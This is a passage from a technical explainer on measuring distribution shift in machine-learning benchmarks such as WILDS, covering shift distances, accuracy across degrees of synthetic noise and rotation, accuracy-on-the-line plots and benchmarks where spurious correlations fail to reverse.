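The larger and the smaller of the two densities add up to $p(x) + q(x)$, whose integral is 2. The lowest possible error is therefore half the integral of the smaller density, and the distance becomes

$$d = 2\left(1 - \int \min\{p(x), q(x)\}\,dx\right)$$

The integral measures how much the two distributions overlap. If they don't overlap, the distance is 2, however far apart they are. Suppose the pinkness of patches runs from 20 to 30 at hospital A, from 35 to 45 at B and from 80 to 90 at C. Pinkness alone always identifies the hospital, so B and C are both at distance 2 from A, although C's staining is much further from A's.

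Pathology images are often close to this ceiling. BIFOLD reported 88–98% accuracy in identifying a slide's hospital, which would give distances of 1.52 to 1.92 in a test with two equally common hospitals. With only ten slides per hospital, as in Camelyon17, the classifier may also learn to recognise individual slides, so the evaluator should hold out whole slides when measuring $e$.

Other measures have a similar problem. In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) define the intensity of a shift by how little the test distribution's range overlaps with the training distribution's. They note that a finite sample of images is typically not enough to calculate this exactly, so they use the distance to the nearest training image instead.

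### Diversity shift and correlation shift

A single distance between training and test data also doesn't show how they differ. Ye and colleagues distinguish diversity shift from correlation shift. In diversity shift, the test data have features that never occur in training, such as a new dye colour, or the reverse. In correlation shift, the same features occur in both, but their link with the label changes, as in the red and green digits. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for a given input does not.

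Let $z$ be a feature that doesn't determine the label, with density $p(z)$ in training and $q(z)$ in the test data. Let $S$ be the set of values that occur in only one of the two, and $T$ the set of values that occur in both. Then:

$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_S |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz$$

Both lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either dataset.

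The digits show how the second formula works. Suppose red and green are equally common in both datasets, and a given colour goes with a given label in 10% of training images and 90% of test images. For each colour, the square root is 0.5 and the sum over the two labels is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, so their product is 0.8. Adding the products for the two colours and halving gives a correlation shift of 0.8. The diversity shift is zero because both colours occur in both datasets.

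Ye and colleagues built this test and estimated a correlation shift of 0.67, somewhat below 0.8. As they made the link in the test set more like the one in the training set, the estimate fell steadily to 0. Two standard distances barely changed. Earth mover's distance, which measures the work needed to turn one distribution into the other, fell from 0.08 to 0.06, and maximum mean discrepancy, which compares average features, from 0.01 to 0.

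The densities for real images aren't known in advance, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell training data from test data, using both the image and its label. They extract eight features from the network, estimate how common each combination of feature values is in each dataset, and approximate the integrals by random sampling. Camelyon17 is the only WILDS dataset they measured. The table compares it with Terra Incognita, a smaller camera-trap dataset, and with three constructed tests. The last column gives the accuracy of their ERM models on the test domains.

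| Dataset | Number of classes | Diversity shift | Correlation shift | ERM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 2 | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 | 94.7 |
| Terra Incognita | 10 | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 | 42.6 |
| PACS | 7 | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 | 81.5 |
| Office-Home | 65 | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.00 | 63.3 |
| Red and green digits | 2 | 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 | 29.9 |

The Camelyon17 estimate is too uncertain to place the dataset on a scale. It is above the theoretical maximum of 1, and its standard error covers most of the possible range. The sampling method can produce values above 1 because it divides by a density that Ye and colleagues fit separately, and errors in that fit carry over into the estimate.

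The estimate also depends on the network that supplies the features. For one test style in one split of PACS, four networks gave diversity shifts of 0.66, 0.81, 1.30 and 2.68 from the same pictures. The estimates varied less between networks on the digits. Ye and colleagues expect the estimates to stabilize when the network has enough capacity, but the PACS figures do not clearly show this.

Camelyon17 may contain spurious correlations despite its correlation shift of 0.00. Gao and colleagues found that stain colour correlates with the tumour label in the training hospitals. If the fifth hospital's colours don't occur in training, they belong to $S$, which the formula for correlation shift excludes.

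The method also leaves out changes in how common each class is, because Ye and colleagues balance the classes before measuring. Balancing is a reasonable way to separate the two kinds of shift, but for camera traps it removes the differences in species frequencies, which are a large part of what changes from place to place.

### Why distance and accuracy loss can differ

Ye and colleagues warn that the size of either shift doesn't show how hard a dataset is. In their results, Office-Home has a much smaller diversity shift than PACS, but accuracy on it is lower. This comparison is rough because the two datasets have different numbers of classes.

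Camelyon17 allows a better comparison, since the task and the hospitals stay the same. Koh and colleagues' model scored 70.3% at the test hospital, while Ye and colleagues' ERM model, which used a different type of network and was pretrained on ImageNet, scored 94.7%. Gao and colleagues reached 90.5% by randomly varying the stain colours during training, compared with 75.3% for the best of the other methods they tried. Any distance calculated directly from the slides would be the same in each case, yet the accuracy differs by more than 20 points.

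The evaluator could instead measure the distance using the features of the model under test. If training with varied colours taught a model to ignore staining, its features for images from different hospitals would be closer together. The distance might then predict the accuracy loss better, but it would depend partly on the model. Two models would have different distances for the same hospital, so their accuracy curves would not share a horizontal axis.

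A large distance can also be harmless. If one hospital printed its name in the corner of every patch, a domain classifier would make no errors and the distance would be 2, but a tumour detector might be unaffected. Conversely, ImageNet-V2, a newer test set made to resemble ImageNet, looks virtually the same to people, but networks lose accuracy on it. Ye and colleagues estimate that it has almost no diversity shift (0.01) but a correlation shift of 0.49, nearly as large as that of the coloured digits.

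### Time gaps and subgroup proportions

Shifts over time can at least be ordered, because an image from 2017 is further from a training set that ends in 2012 than an image from 2014 is. On FMoW, average accuracy was 1.7 points lower on validation images from 2013 to 2015 than on those from before 2013. Compared with the older test images, accuracy was 6.7 points lower on all the newer ones and 11.6 points lower on those from 2017, the last year in the data.

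Some of this decline may be due to harder images. The mixed-to-test comparison accounts for this by testing both models on the same images. The model trained partly on later images scored 4.4 points higher than the original model on the whole later test set and 6.2 points higher on the 2017 images. The disadvantage of training only on old images therefore seems to grow with time.

Splitting satellite images by year doesn't isolate one type of shift, because towns grow and new satellites enter service, such as WorldView-3 in 2014. Koh and colleagues found no sharp change in accuracy when WorldView-3 images arrived, and the gradual decline suggests other causes. An evaluator can choose a year but can't control how much the world changed in it, or test on years after the data ends.

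Evaluators have more control over shifts in subgroup proportions. The five FMoW regions don't overlap, so evaluators can mix them in any proportion. For images from 2016 onwards, a test set with 10% African and 90% European images would give an expected accuracy of 53.3%, and reversing the proportions would give 34.6%. This is the same weighted average as in the Camelyon17 blend, but it is more useful here because the shift itself is a change in proportions. A user who knows the regional mix of future images can calculate the expected accuracy, provided the images within each region stay similar. Changing the proportions in the training data has less predictable effects, and evaluators have to retrain the model to measure them.

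Reweighting is harder on CivilComments, where one comment can mention several identities. Giving more weight to comments that mention Black people also changes the share that mention LGBTQ people. To control every proportion separately, an evaluator would have to divide the comments by toxicity and by every combination of the eight identities, which makes 512 groups. Koh and colleagues warn that accuracy on such combinations is hard to estimate from this dataset, because toxic comments and some identities are rare.

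## What a test at one degree of shift can hide

A benchmark with a fixed shift gives only two points on the curve of accuracy against degree of shift: the in-distribution (ID) score, with no shift, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) score, at whatever degree the data happen to have. Many curves pass through those two points. Suppose an evaluator could restain slides from the Camelyon17 training hospitals in five steps of increasing shift, and accuracy at the fifth step was 70.3%, the same as at the real test hospital. The three invented curves in this table would then all give the same benchmark result.

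| Step | Steady decline | Early collapse | Late collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ID score) | 93.2 | 93.2 | 93.2 |
| 1 | 88.6 | 73.0 | 93.0 |
| 2 | 84.0 | 72.0 | 92.8 |
| 3 | 79.5 | 71.5 | 92.5 |
| 4 | 74.9 | 71.0 | 92.0 |
| 5 (OOD score) | 70.3 | 70.3 | 70.3 |

At a hospital two steps from the training data, the detector would be right 84.0%, 72.0% or 92.8% of the time, depending on the curve. The two scores also don't determine its accuracy at a sixth step.

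Li and colleagues make this argument about most OOD benchmarks, including WILDS. They worry especially that if one model beats another at the tested degree, readers may conclude that it is more robust in general, when it might do far worse at other degrees. Reporting only an average over several degrees, as Hendrycks and Dietterich did for their corrupted photographs, also hides how accuracy changes from one degree to the next. The steady decline above averages 79.5% over steps 1 to 5, the same as a model that scored 79.5% at every step.

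### What follows from ranking the degrees

Li and colleagues define degree by rank alone, so they call one model more robust than another to degree $d$ if it is more accurate in the domain with rank $d$. This does not establish which model is more robust to other degrees.

The shape of a curve therefore depends partly on how the evaluator spaced the steps. If the fifth step changed the stain ten times as much as the others, the late collapse above might look gentle once the evaluator added more steps in between. But if one model ranks first at a mild degree and another at a stronger one, that remains true however the evaluator numbers the degrees.

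For the experiments, Li and colleagues altered existing images in three ways. The first dataset, NoisyMNIST, adds random noise to the MNIST digits. Pixel values $x$ run from 0 to 1, and at degree $d$ each becomes

$$\tilde{x} = \text{clip}(x + 0.08\,d\,\varepsilon)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and "clip" moves any value outside the range back to 0 or 1. The degree runs from 0 to 10, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0 to 0.8, in steps of 0.08.

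RotatedMNIST turns the digits by up to 80 degrees, in steps of 10. LowLightCIFAR10 darkens the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, and adds the kind of noise that cameras produce in poor light. It is the most realistic of the three, although it changes brightness and noise together.

Every digit test set is made from the same 10,000 originals, so a drop in performance can't be because some sets started with harder images, a problem that complicated the wheat field comparison. The ten noisy test sets also need no new labels.

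### Accuracy curves for noisy digits

Li and colleagues trained models with ERM and more than 20 domain generalization methods on digits at degrees 0 and 1. They began with a four-layer convolutional network (CNN). For each method, they trained 20 models with different random starting points and settings.

For each method, the table gives the average accuracy of the three models that did best on unshifted digits. CAD discourages the network from using features that reveal the domain, and Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains.

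| Degree | Noise (standard deviation) | ERM | CAD | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 99.5 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 98.7 | 98.8 | 98.9 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 97.3 | 98.6 | 98.0 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 82.7 | 95.0 | 93.8 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 48.4 | 77.7 | 81.1 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 22.0 | 48.1 | 64.7 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 12.9 | 26.4 | 49.5 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 10.0 | 17.4 | 38.7 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 10.8 | 13.5 | 30.2 |
| 9 | 0.72 | 9.8 | 12.3 | 25.6 |
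| 10 | 0.80 | 10.1 | 11.6 | 21.4 |

ERM scores 99.4% at degree 0 and 10.1% at degree 10, and CAD scores almost the same, with 99.3% and 11.6%. At degree 4, however, CAD is 29.3 points ahead. A benchmark with only degrees 0 and 10 would miss this difference. So would one with only degrees 0 and 2, because all three methods still score above 97% at degree 2.

Li and colleagues looked for the cause of the sharp fall by comparing the best ERM model and the best CAD model at degree 10, using heat maps of the image areas that affect a model's answer. The ERM model relied on small local details, while the CAD model relied more on the overall shape of the digit. Both kinds of feature work on clean digits, but noise destroys the local details first. This explanation is plausible, though the published heat maps show only a few examples.

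ERM's accuracy takes about three steps of shift to collapse on the noisy digits, but only one on the low-light photographs. With ResNet-50, a much larger network, the three ERM models with the best accuracy at degree 8 averaged 74.1% at degree 0, 73.5% at degree 1 and 18.3% at degree 2. Accuracy then stayed between 17% and 20% through degree 10, compared with 10% for guessing. An evaluator who tested only at degree 10 might blame extreme darkness for a failure that had already happened at degree 2. It is harder to judge how sudden the failure was, because the degree numbers don't measure how much the photographs change between degrees 1 and 2.

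### A ranking that reverses

Li and colleagues also asked how well a model's score at degree 4 predicts its performance under slightly stronger noise. For each method, they took the three models with the highest accuracy at degree 4 and tested them at degrees 5 and 6. The table shows five of the nine methods they reported. VREx penalizes differences in loss between training domains, and SD (spectral decoupling) penalizes large output values.

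| Method | CNN, degree 4 | CNN, degree 5 | CNN, degree 6 | ResNet-50, degree 4 | ResNet-50, degree 5 | ResNet-50, degree 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 | 78.8 | 50.6 | 30.5 |
| Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 | 85.4 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| SD | 81.7 | 57.7 | 35.7 | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |
| VREx | 90.1 | 74.3 | 53.4 | 64.6 | 32.1 | 17.4 |

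With the small CNN, CAD leads Mixup by 0.9 points at degree 4, but Mixup leads by 5.4 points at degree 5 and by 10.6 at degree 6. Someone who tested only at degree 4 would choose CAD and have the worse model as soon as the noise increased.

CAD's lead at degree 4 is small, however. The three CAD models varied by about 1.0 point and the three Mixup models by 0.4, so a careful evaluator would call it a tie. Mixup's lead at degree 6 is much larger than the variation between models. Similarly, SD and ERM on ResNet-50 are 0.4 points apart at degree 4 and 21.7 points apart at degree 6. The table is therefore evidence that methods tied at one degree can differ greatly at another. It is weaker evidence that a clear winner can become a clear loser.

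ERM itself also suffers large drops. With the CNN, it lost 30.1 points between degrees 4 and 5 and another 21.2 by degree 6. With ResNet-50, it lost 13.4 points and then 29.2, so the larger network delayed the drop but did not prevent it. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with EfficientNet-B0, which is between the two in size. Training on more degrees of noise also helped, but they judged the problem far from solved.

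They usually describe the falls in relative terms, which makes them sound larger. In their most extreme case, VREx on ResNet-50 drops from 64.6% to 32.1% in one step, a relative fall of 50.3% and an absolute fall of 32.5 points. They also call the step from degree 4 to degree 5 slight, though it raises the standard deviation of the noise by a quarter, from 0.32 to 0.40.

The reversal between degrees 4 and 5 also depends on how the models were chosen. It appears when models are picked by their accuracy at degree 4, which is oracle selection because it uses labelled test data from a degree that training did not include. In the earlier table, where models are picked by their accuracy on clean digits, Mixup already leads CAD at degree 4, by 81.1% to 77.7%. CAD leads at degree 3, by 95.0% to 93.8%, but that gap is too small to rule out chance.

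ERM's accuracy collapses between degrees 4 and 5 under either selection rule. The CNN models picked on clean digits lost 26.4 points, only slightly less than those picked at degree 4. But the selection rule greatly changed ERM's accuracy at degree 4, which was 77.8% for models picked at that degree and 48.4% for models picked on clean digits, even though the latter were 99.4% accurate on clean digits. Camelyon17 has a similar problem, since models that perform almost identically at the training hospitals perform very differently at the new one.

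### From strong shifts to mild ones

Li and colleagues tested whether robustness to a strong shift guarantees robustness to every milder one. If it did, a developer could collect training data only for the worst conditions. They trained ERM models on clean and strongly shifted images, and compared them with models trained on clean images alone or on clean and mildly shifted images.

The guarantee mostly held for noise, where models that did better under strong noise generally also did better under mild noise. A likely reason is that noise removes information gradually as it increases, so whatever a model can still recognise in a very noisy digit is also present in a less noisy one.

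With rotation, by contrast, training on clean and strongly rotated digits did not make models robust to the angles in between. At the mildest angles, it could even make them worse than models trained only on upright digits. A digit turned by 80 degrees is no noisier than one turned by 30, and a network can learn the two extremes separately without learning how rotation relates them. Results were much the same for two networks of very different sizes. Most domain generalization methods helped only to a limited extent.

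Testing only on very dark photographs can also make it hard to choose between models. On the low-light photographs at degree 10, which is near-total darkness, the best three ResNet-50 models trained with IRM scored 15.1% and the best three trained with ERM scored 17.5%. On unshifted photographs, the same IRM models scored only 30.0%, while the same ERM models scored 71.5%. Both methods are close to guessing at degree 10, so a test there has little power to separate a usable model from a useless one.

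Li and colleagues conclude that some shifts may require training data from every degree of shift the model must handle, while for others, such as noise, data from the severe end may be enough.

### Pretrained models and unfamiliar noise

Li and colleagues tested whether large-scale pretraining makes accuracy fall less as the shift grows, as one might expect given that CLIP was trained on such a wide range of images. They trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features using clean digits. This table gives its accuracy on noisy digits.

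| Model, trained on clean digits only | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | 98.4 | 39.8 | 24.8 | 16.7 | 12.4 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 98.1 | 55.4 | 35.9 | 26.4 | 21.1 |
| ViT-B/32, pretrained on ImageNet | 98.4 | 69.7 | 51.7 | 36.1 | 25.6 |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP | 98.8 | 89.7 | 71.2 | 48.2 | 31.2 |

The CLIP version of ResNet-50 lost 42.7 points at the mildest degree of noise (degree 1). A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the digits did about as well as the CLIP version on clean digits, but was more than 40 points ahead at degree 1. The vision transformer (ViT-B/32) lost less but followed a similar pattern.

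Li and colleagues suggest that this kind of noise is very rare in ImageNet and in the images used to train CLIP. Rotation is more common, and the pretrained models handled it only slightly worse than models trained from scratch at mild and moderate angles, and much better at large ones. A test at a single angle could therefore have favoured either approach, depending on the angle.

When Li and colleagues added a little training data with degree 1 noise, the accuracy of the CLIP ResNet-50 on digits with degree 2 noise rose from 35.9% to 86.3%. Linear probing adjusts only the last layer, so the network already had the features it needed, but the classifier trained on clean digits had not used the right ones. Linear probing also puts CLIP at a disadvantage in the comparison with training from scratch, and the result doesn't show how a fully fine-tuned CLIP model would behave.

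The ranking of these models also reverses, on firmer evidence than the ranking of CAD and Mixup. Li and colleagues selected the models using only data from the training degrees. With ResNet-50 and training data from degrees 0 and 1, ImageNet pretraining beat CLIP at degree 2, by 90.2% to 86.3%. The two were nearly tied at degree 3 (62.9% and 63.0%), and CLIP led at degree 4, by 41.2% to 33.1%. Both leads are well outside the variation over three runs.

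On photographs of 15 kinds of bird, the ImageNet models generally did better than CLIP. With the vision transformer, adding noise widened their lead from 3.9 points on clean photographs to 33.9 at degree 10. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that robustness learned in pretraining may not transfer to a different task. But the birds come from ImageNet, so the ImageNet models had already trained on labeled examples of these categories. The lead also didn't always grow steadily. When Li and colleagues lowered the resolution instead, the lead with ResNet-50 shrank from 4.4 points to 0.2 at degree 5, then grew to 5.6 at degree 10.

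### How much this applies to WILDS

Two scores, one without shift and one at a single degree of shift, cannot determine how performance changes as the shift grows. This logical point is the strongest argument against relying on one degree. Evidence is mixed on how often doing so misleads people.

The ranking of methods mostly stayed the same even between degrees 4 and 6. With the CNN, the rankings of the nine methods at these two degrees differ only by four swaps between neighbours. Their Spearman correlation is 0.93 (1 means identical rankings, 0 means unrelated ones). For ResNet-50 it is about 0.8. An evaluator who chose by the degree 4 scores would usually have picked a good method for degree 6, but would not have known how accurate it would be there.

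*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) found even more stable rankings under artificial corruptions. Across 13 models, the ranking by accuracy on clean images had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the ranking on corruption families held out for testing. This result concerns the type of shift more than its degree, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that rankings are generally fragile.

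*Later Is Better* (2026) reports results at every degree of shift. It starts from DeiT-S, a standard vision transformer, and saves computation by reducing the number of image pieces the network processes. One version reduces the number equally in every layer, and the other reduces it more in later layers.

| Severity | Even reduction | Later reduction | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.40 | 79.68 | 0.28 |
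| 1 | 70.52 | 71.04 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 64.33 | 64.99 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 59.06 | 59.89 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 50.06 | 51.12 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 37.99 | 39.16 | 1.17 |

The second version is more accurate throughout, so a test at any one severity would have identified the better model. It would not have shown how the advantage changes with severity, and the advantage is about four times as large at severity 5 as on clean images. Accuracy also declines gradually, but each figure averages 15 types of corruption. The average could decline smoothly even if accuracy collapsed at severity 2 for one type and severity 4 for another. Two versions of one network are also more likely to keep the same ranking across severities than two very different models.

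Applying the results on noisy digits to WILDS relies on analogy. Handwritten digits are far simpler than tissue slides, and nobody has measured how accuracy changes as the shift between the actual Camelyon17 hospitals increases. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022), which evaluated more than 31,000 models on 172 pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution datasets, starts from the observation that results on synthetic corruptions do not necessarily transfer to real shifts.

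Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) found in *The Many Faces of Robustness* that improvements on artificial tests can carry over to real shifts. Some methods consistently helped with changes in texture and local image statistics, but not with others, such as changes of geographic location. This suggests that the analogy with noise is more reasonable for staining in Camelyon17 than for the satellite images in FMoW, where the buildings themselves differ between regions. Robustness to staining could plausibly break down at some degree of shift, but that degree is unknown, and Li and colleagues think it depends on the shift and the task.

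### What a score from a fixed shift supports

The 70.3% accuracy on Camelyon17 is evidence of how well the detector works at the fifth hospital. If that hospital wants to use the detector on similar slides, it doesn't need to know the accuracy at other degrees of shift, and the model that scores higher there is the better choice. An agency that maps buildings in Africa can likewise use the FMoW score for Africa directly, as long as its images resemble those in the test set. Users like these gain more from additional labelled examples from the same place than from a test at five levels of an artificial shift such as staining.

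A score can also cover many degrees without separating them. Let $w_d$ be the share of future data at degree $d$, and $a_d$ a model's accuracy there. The expected accuracy is again a weighted average:

$$A = \sum_d w_d\, a_d$$

The test cameras in iWildCam were chosen at random, so they include mild and severe shifts in roughly the proportions in which these occur. Ordinary accuracy on them therefore estimates $A$, whatever the shape of the curve. The estimate no longer holds if the proportions change.

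If half of the future noisy digits are at degree 3 and half at degree 5, the models in the earlier table that did best on clean digits would score 71.5% with CAD and 79.2% with Mixup. CAD is slightly ahead at degree 3, so a user who expects this mixture but tests only at degree 3 would choose the worse method.

A single score is more informative if we assume that accuracy never rises as the shift grows. The score at the tested degree is then a minimum for milder degrees of the same type and a maximum for stronger ones. In the invented restaining example, accuracy at steps 1 to 4 would lie between 70.3% and 93.2%. The assumption is reasonable for noise, but not for models trained on upright and strongly rotated digits, which can do worse at the angles in between. It also can't be applied directly to the real hospitals, because nobody has ranked them along one type of shift.

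A company that sells a detector to hundreds of hospitals needs to know more than its accuracy at one degree of shift, and so does a single hospital whose staining drifts over the years. Occasional accuracy checks would catch a steady decline while it is still small. If accuracy instead collapsed late, the checks would look normal until shortly before the detector failed, so the hospital would do better to monitor the staining itself.

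Methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled images could fill in results for some of the untested degrees of shift. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* tested such estimates under artificial shifts. The best ones used only the model's confidence in its own answers and were off by an average of 4.9 points. But *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that one performance prediction method, NI, became less effective as corruption grew more severe. Many other methods still worked on datasets with strong shifts, such as NICO++, so it is unclear how much severity alone limits them.

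## Why models with higher ordinary accuracy look more robust

A developer who can't test a model at every degree of shift can still measure its in-distribution (ID) accuracy. On many datasets, ID accuracy is a good guide to which models will do best out of distribution (OOD). If we plot each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy for these datasets, the points lie close to a rising straight line, a pattern known as accuracy on the line.

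Miller, Taori and colleagues documented the pattern in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained many models on the same data, varying the model type, settings, random seed and amount of training data. They tested each model with and without the shift and plotted its two accuracies as one point. The study covered more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers.

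### How the plot works

Both axes use a probit scale. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The probit of an accuracy is the $z$ at which that share equals the accuracy, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where accuracy has little room to rise. Miller and colleagues found that the points followed a straight line much more closely on this scale. The line has the form

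$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{OOD}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{ID}}) + b$$

On a hypothetical line with $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, a model with 84.1% ID accuracy would have 69.1% OOD accuracy, and one with 97.7% would have 93.3%. The ID-OOD gap is 15.0 points for the first model and 4.4 for the second. The second model looks much more robust, but its gap is smaller only because its ID accuracy is higher.

Miller and colleagues therefore recommend judging a new training method by whether its models lie above the line that ERM models follow. Results for larger models show why this matters. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), a test of image classifiers on generated images with gradually increasing shifts, larger models lost less accuracy, but they also had higher ID accuracy. Within one family of models, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy was −0.358 after the researchers removed the effect of ID accuracy,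 so the extra parameters did not explain the improvement.

But a model can be above the line without being better. Suppose the second model above sorts images into ten classes, and we make it guess at random on half of them. Its ID accuracy falls to about 54% and its OOD accuracy to about 52%. The line predicts only 34% OOD accuracy for a model with 54% ID accuracy, so the damaged model is well above it. Miller and colleagues point out this trick and recommend reporting both accuracies.

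### Which WILDS datasets fit the line

The table shows how well a straight line fits the points. An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect fit. CIFAR-10.2 is a newer test set built to resemble CIFAR-10.

| Training data | Shift | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 0.44 |
| FMoW | Later years | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, models pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 |
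| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |

On FMoW's satellite images, the linear fit was almost as good as on CIFAR-10.2. More training data, longer training or different settings moved models along the line but not off it. Models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned also stayed on the line. On iWildCam, these models followed a different line from models trained from scratch, perhaps because ImageNet's photographs come from more varied viewpoints than the training cameras' images.

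On Camelyon17, ID and OOD accuracy did not follow a clear line, because models with the same ID accuracy varied widely in their accuracy at the test hospital. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation, but strong data augmentation reduced the variation. One possible cause is that patches from the same slide resemble each other, so a model tends to get many of them right or wrong together. Miller and colleagues imitated this by building CIFAR-10 test sets from altered copies of a few images, and OOD accuracy became more variable. Building the training set this way had a much smaller effect.

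### Why the points form a line

Miller and colleagues use a simple model to show how a line could arise. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, and the two classes form round, bell-shaped clouds around opposite centres. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by $\alpha$ and the spread of each cloud by $\gamma$. It also moves the centres apart in a random direction. When $d$ is large, that direction is almost perpendicular to the direction a linear classifier uses to separate the classes, so this movement barely affects its accuracy. The probits of accuracy before and after the shift then lie near a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, and the possible deviation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$.

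The argument holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the classifier learned. It fails when a spurious correlation reverses, because the data then change in a feature that the classifier uses.

Despite the good fits, Miller and colleagues argue that raising ID accuracy is not enough, because some shifts have no line and, where there is one, better pretraining may lift models above it. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues add that developers can use the pattern to choose between models, but need labelled OOD data to find the line's slope and height before they can use it to estimate OOD accuracy.

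### When a shortcut still works in the test domain

A more basic objection is that the line may reflect a weakness in the benchmarks. If models often rely on spurious correlations, some improvements in ID accuracy should reduce OOD accuracy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that this trade-off rarely appears because the spurious correlations remain too useful in most test domains.

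Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many of the images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis, and the model learned to use the tube as a cue. If most patients with collapsed lungs at a second hospital also had tubes in their X-rays, the model would score well there too. It could still miss the condition in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

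Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call such a benchmark misspecified, meaning that a model can use every correlation in the training data and still do well in the test domain. According to their earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test is useful only if the correlation between the non-causal feature and the label reverses in the test domain or becomes weak enough relative to the noise.

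The red and green digits show what "weak enough" means. Shape gives the right label 75% of the time in every domain. Suppose colour gives it 85% of the time in training. One model uses only shape, another uses only colour, and a third uses colour on a random half of the images and shape on the rest. Their ranking by OOD accuracy depends on how often colour gives the right label in the test domain.

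| Colour is right in the test domain | Shape only (ID 75%) | Half colour (ID 80%) | Colour only (ID 85%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 75.0 | 80.0 | 85.0 |
| 80% | 75.0 | 77.5 | 80.0 |
| 75% | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| 60% | 75.0 | 67.5 | 60.0 |
| 10% | 75.0 | 42.5 | 10.0 |

If colour is right $r$% of the time in the test domain, the three models lie on the line

$$A_{\text{OOD}} = 75 + \frac{r - 75}{10}\,(A_{\text{ID}} - 75)$$

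The line rises when $r$ is above 75 and falls when $r$ is below 75. At 80%, colour is less reliable than it was in training, but the model that relies entirely on colour still scores highest. Relying on colour lowers accuracy only when colour becomes less reliable than shape.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar experiment with trained models, in which the link between colour and label reversed between training and test. When colour agreed with the label 98% of the time in training, ERM's training accuracy approached 99%, but its test accuracy was 14%. A model that used only shape scored about 85% in both training and test.

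### Which benchmarks pass

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading OOD datasets and found that most showed accuracy on the line. They recommend looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that change established correlations.

By their criterion, FMoW is a poor test of reliance on spurious correlations, and so is iWildCam for pretrained models. The red and green digits are a suitable test, since colour predicts the correct label only 10% of the time in the test domain. Camelyon17 is a better candidate than FMoW because models tested on it did not follow a clear line. According to Stanford HAI, the group also found that spurious correlations were a concern in CivilComments, a dataset of online comments.

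Choosing a suitable test domain isn't enough, because training data can make the test much easier. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes experiments that added another domain to the coloured digits. When colour mostly agreed with the label in the new domain, models still did far worse on the reversed domain than on the others. When the new domain also had the reversed link, the difference was much smaller.

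"Misspecified" here refers to one purpose. The FMoW score is still useful to an agency that maps buildings in Africa.

The line is also an imperfect sign of misspecification, because its slope depends on which models we plot. In the row where colour is right 60% of the time, relying on colour lowers accuracy in the test domain. But the half-colour model, which scores 80% and 67.5%, still beats an undertrained model that uses only shape and scores 60% in both domains. If we plotted many undertrained models, the line could therefore slope upward even though relying on the shortcut does harm.

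A falling line does not always mean that a spurious correlation has reversed. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that noisy data combined with nuisance features can be enough to make ID and OOD accuracy negatively correlated. They also proved a lower bound on OOD error for a linear classifier under these conditions.

### Searching for hidden subsets with OODSelect

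A shortcut may work on some examples in a test domain and fail on others. Average accuracy on that domain could then rise with in-distribution accuracy, even if models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse on part of the data. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents OODSelect, a method that searches for examples where this happens.

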